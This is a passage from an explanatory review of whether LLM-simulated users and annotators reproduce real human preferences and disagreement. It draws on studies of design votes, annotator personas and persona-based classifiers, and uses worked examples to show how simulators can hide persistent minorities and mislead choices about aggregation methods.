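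Flattery from real users tended to make the chatbots more flattering in their next turn, while flattery from simulated users tended to make them less so. A policy trained in conversation with these simulators would therefore learn from exchanges that real users seldom have, even if the simulators scored every exchange correctly.

### Does describing someone make the simulation more accurate?

When a simulator predicts individuals poorly, a natural remedy is to give it more information about each person. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested this with visual designs in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*. They used 29 studies that organisations had run on UXtweak, a platform for testing designs with users, where the researchers work. In these studies, 2,073 people had completed 78 tasks, such as choosing between versions of an app screen. The researchers gave OpenAI's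 GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the same designs and instructions.

In the main version, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience and produced answers for many people at once. The most popular design among these simulated answers matched the most popular design among real people in 53% of tasks. GPT-5.2 matched in 65%, but showed no significant improvement on the study's measures. Removing all the details about the audience barely changed how closely the answers matched real ones.

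When the model simulated people one at a time, the simulated votes differed significantly from the real ones in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% when it simulated a whole audience. The normalised entropy of the votes, which is 0 when everyone picks the same design and 1 when votes split evenly, shows why.

| Source of votes | Average entropy | Two-way split with that entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.86 | 72–28 |
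| One prompt for the whole audience | 0.93 | 65–35 |
| One prompt per person | 0.28 | 95–5 |

Simulating each person separately would suggest that almost everyone agreed, while simulating the whole audience together would show somewhat more division than really existed. Kuric and colleagues found that lowering the temperature did not bring the audience simulation closer to people's actual votes. Aggregation rules take the split in votes as input, so either error could change the policy.

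A simulated person may also label like someone other than the person described. Sarumi and colleagues compared the labels from their Llama 2 personas with those of the original annotators. In the abuse dataset, seven of the eight human experts most resembled Olivia, and the eighth most resembled Sophia, both personas of white British women. None of the other six personas was the closest match for any expert. In the hate-speech dataset, the persona of a male Muslim migrant resembled two annotators from the group with a Western background.

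*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, with language models agreeing with human annotators 89% of the time on ordinary prompts. Both judged answers to coding questions from the viewpoint of a described user, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. The annotators were graduate students imagining what these users would prefer, so the result shows that the models' judgments resemble people's guesses about a beginner, not that the models can predict what a particular beginner wants. The sample was also small and included only cases where at least two of the AI judges agreed. On prompts rewritten to suit the user, agreement was lower and the results were inconclusive.

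A developer who relies only on an LLM judge can pick the wrong method. In the personalised soups experiment, GPT-4 and people both preferred merged policies to ordinary RLHF. But GPT-4 also preferred them to a single policy given the desired styles in its prompt, while people preferred the prompted policy.

### Who disagrees with whom

Correct averages can be enough to find out which chatbot is more popular, but aggregation also depends on whether the same people are outvoted each time.

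Suppose users ask a chatbot about ten divisive topics. On each topic, 60% prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and the chatbot always gives the majority's answer. In the real population, the same 40% are in the minority every time, so they never get the answer they want. A simulator reproduces the 60–40 split on every topic but draws each person's view on each topic independently.

| Result of following the majority | Real population | Simulated population |
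|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics on which people get their way | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| People who never get their way | 40% | About 0.01% |
| People who get their way on fewer than three topics | 40% | About 1% |

The simulation gets every average right, and if everyone cares equally about each topic, its mean utility matches that of the real population. But it contains no group that always loses, so a worst-off rule would seem pointless and a clustering method would have no groups to find. The simulation would also appear to support defending majority rule on the grounds that people who lose on one question will win on another, which is false for the real population.

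Simulated teachers can also make people seem to divide into groups more neatly than they do. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering step sorted every simulated rater correctly, but the raters in each group followed the same written instructions. Real people who agree about length may disagree about tone, so a clustering method has more chances to fail with them than with programmed groups.

Errors about individuals matter even more for personalised policies. Suppose 70% of people prefer short answers, and a simulator gets this share right but assigns the preference to people at random. The assigned preference would match the real one for an average of 58% of people (0.7² + 0.3²). Training a separate policy for each person on those labels would therefore satisfy fewer people than giving everybody short answers, which would satisfy 70%. In the simulation, however, the personalised policies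 would appear to satisfy everyone, because each simulated user would get the answer length they were assigned to prefer.

### The same method with real and simulated disagreement

The best test would train one policy on labels from real people with opposed preferences and another on labels from simulations of those people, using the same aggregation rule, and then compare the two policies. None of the studies described here does this. *AlpacaFarm* trained the same methods on human and simulated labels but did not separate raters who disagreed. *PRISM-X* trained its models on human labels only and used the simulators to evaluate them.

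Sarumi and colleagues come closest, although they trained text classifiers rather than policies. They applied the same methods to labels from human annotators and from their personas. One classifier received only the text. Another also received a code identifying the annotator, so it could learn how each annotator tended to label. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

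| Labels | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with annotator's code | Abuse, text only | Abuse, with annotator's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 68.6 | 77.6 | 85.9 | 88.5 |
| Individual personas | 72.2 | 69.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |

On both datasets, knowing who gave each label raised the score with human labels (by 9.0 points for hate speech) but lowered it with persona labels. A researcher who tested only on personas would have concluded that keeping annotators' labels separate had no benefit.

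This likely happened because the personas agreed with one another too much. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hate speech, it was 0.35 among people and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the individual personas, depending on the temperature. The scores in the table come from the lowest temperatures, where the personas agreed most. The experiment shows that simulated disagreement can reverse a conclusion about method, but Llama 2 is an old and fairly small model, so we can't infer how often current simulators would do so.

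### Simulators trained on human behaviour

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o with a written profile is a basic simulator, and they point to more advanced ones. HumanLM (2026) uses reinforcement learning to align a simulated user's inner state with how real people behaved. Another project trains simulators over whole conversations so that they stay in character. DeepPersona generates life stories with hundreds of details.

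Training a simulator on human data should help with unnatural style, but it won't necessarily preserve disagreement. Suppose a simulator has little information about a person except that 70% of similar people prefer short answers. If training rewards each correct prediction, the simulator scores highest by predicting "short" every time, which is right 70% of the time. Reproducing the 70–30 split at random would be right only 58% of the time. The more accurate simulator would therefore show everyone in the group preferring short answers, even though 30% of them don't.

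A loss that rewards accurate probabilities would avoid this problem, since the best prediction would be 70%. The simulator would still need to learn whether the 30% who want long answers also share views on other questions. That requires many labels from each person, and researchers would have to test the simulator on combinations of answers as well as individual answers.

Two datasets each provide part of the data needed for such a test. *PRISM-X* links people's earlier labels and profiles to their later judgements of finished models, but its participants wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment includes prompts that many people rated, so it records direct disagreements. Researchers could give a simulator some of each rater's labels and check whether it reproduces the rest, including which raters disagree with each other. They could then use each aggregation rule to train one policy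 on the real labels and another on the simulated labels, and ask the original raters to judge both.
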